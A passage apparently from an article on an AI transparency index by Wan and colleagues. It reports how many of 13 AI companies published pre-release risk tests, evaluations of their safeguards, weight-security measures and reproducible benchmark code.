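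Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only three published any evaluation of whether their protections worked. Wan and colleagues suspect that liability is part of the reason, because a good capability score helps sell a product, while a risk score can be used in a lawsuit. A legal duty to publish should help, because it would remove the disadvantage of publishing when competitors don't.

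Asking companies for information also helped. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about how they protected their models' weights, even though they had promised the White House they would protect them. By the end of the 2025 exercise, 8 of the 13 companies had described their measures, some of them because they were asked to for the index.

Outsiders could not check most of what companies did publish. Twelve of the 13 released capability scores, but only AI21 Labs and IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and none said how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Only IBM released a risk evaluation that others could reproduce. The record-keeping rule that New York dropped from its law was meant to make such tests repeatable.
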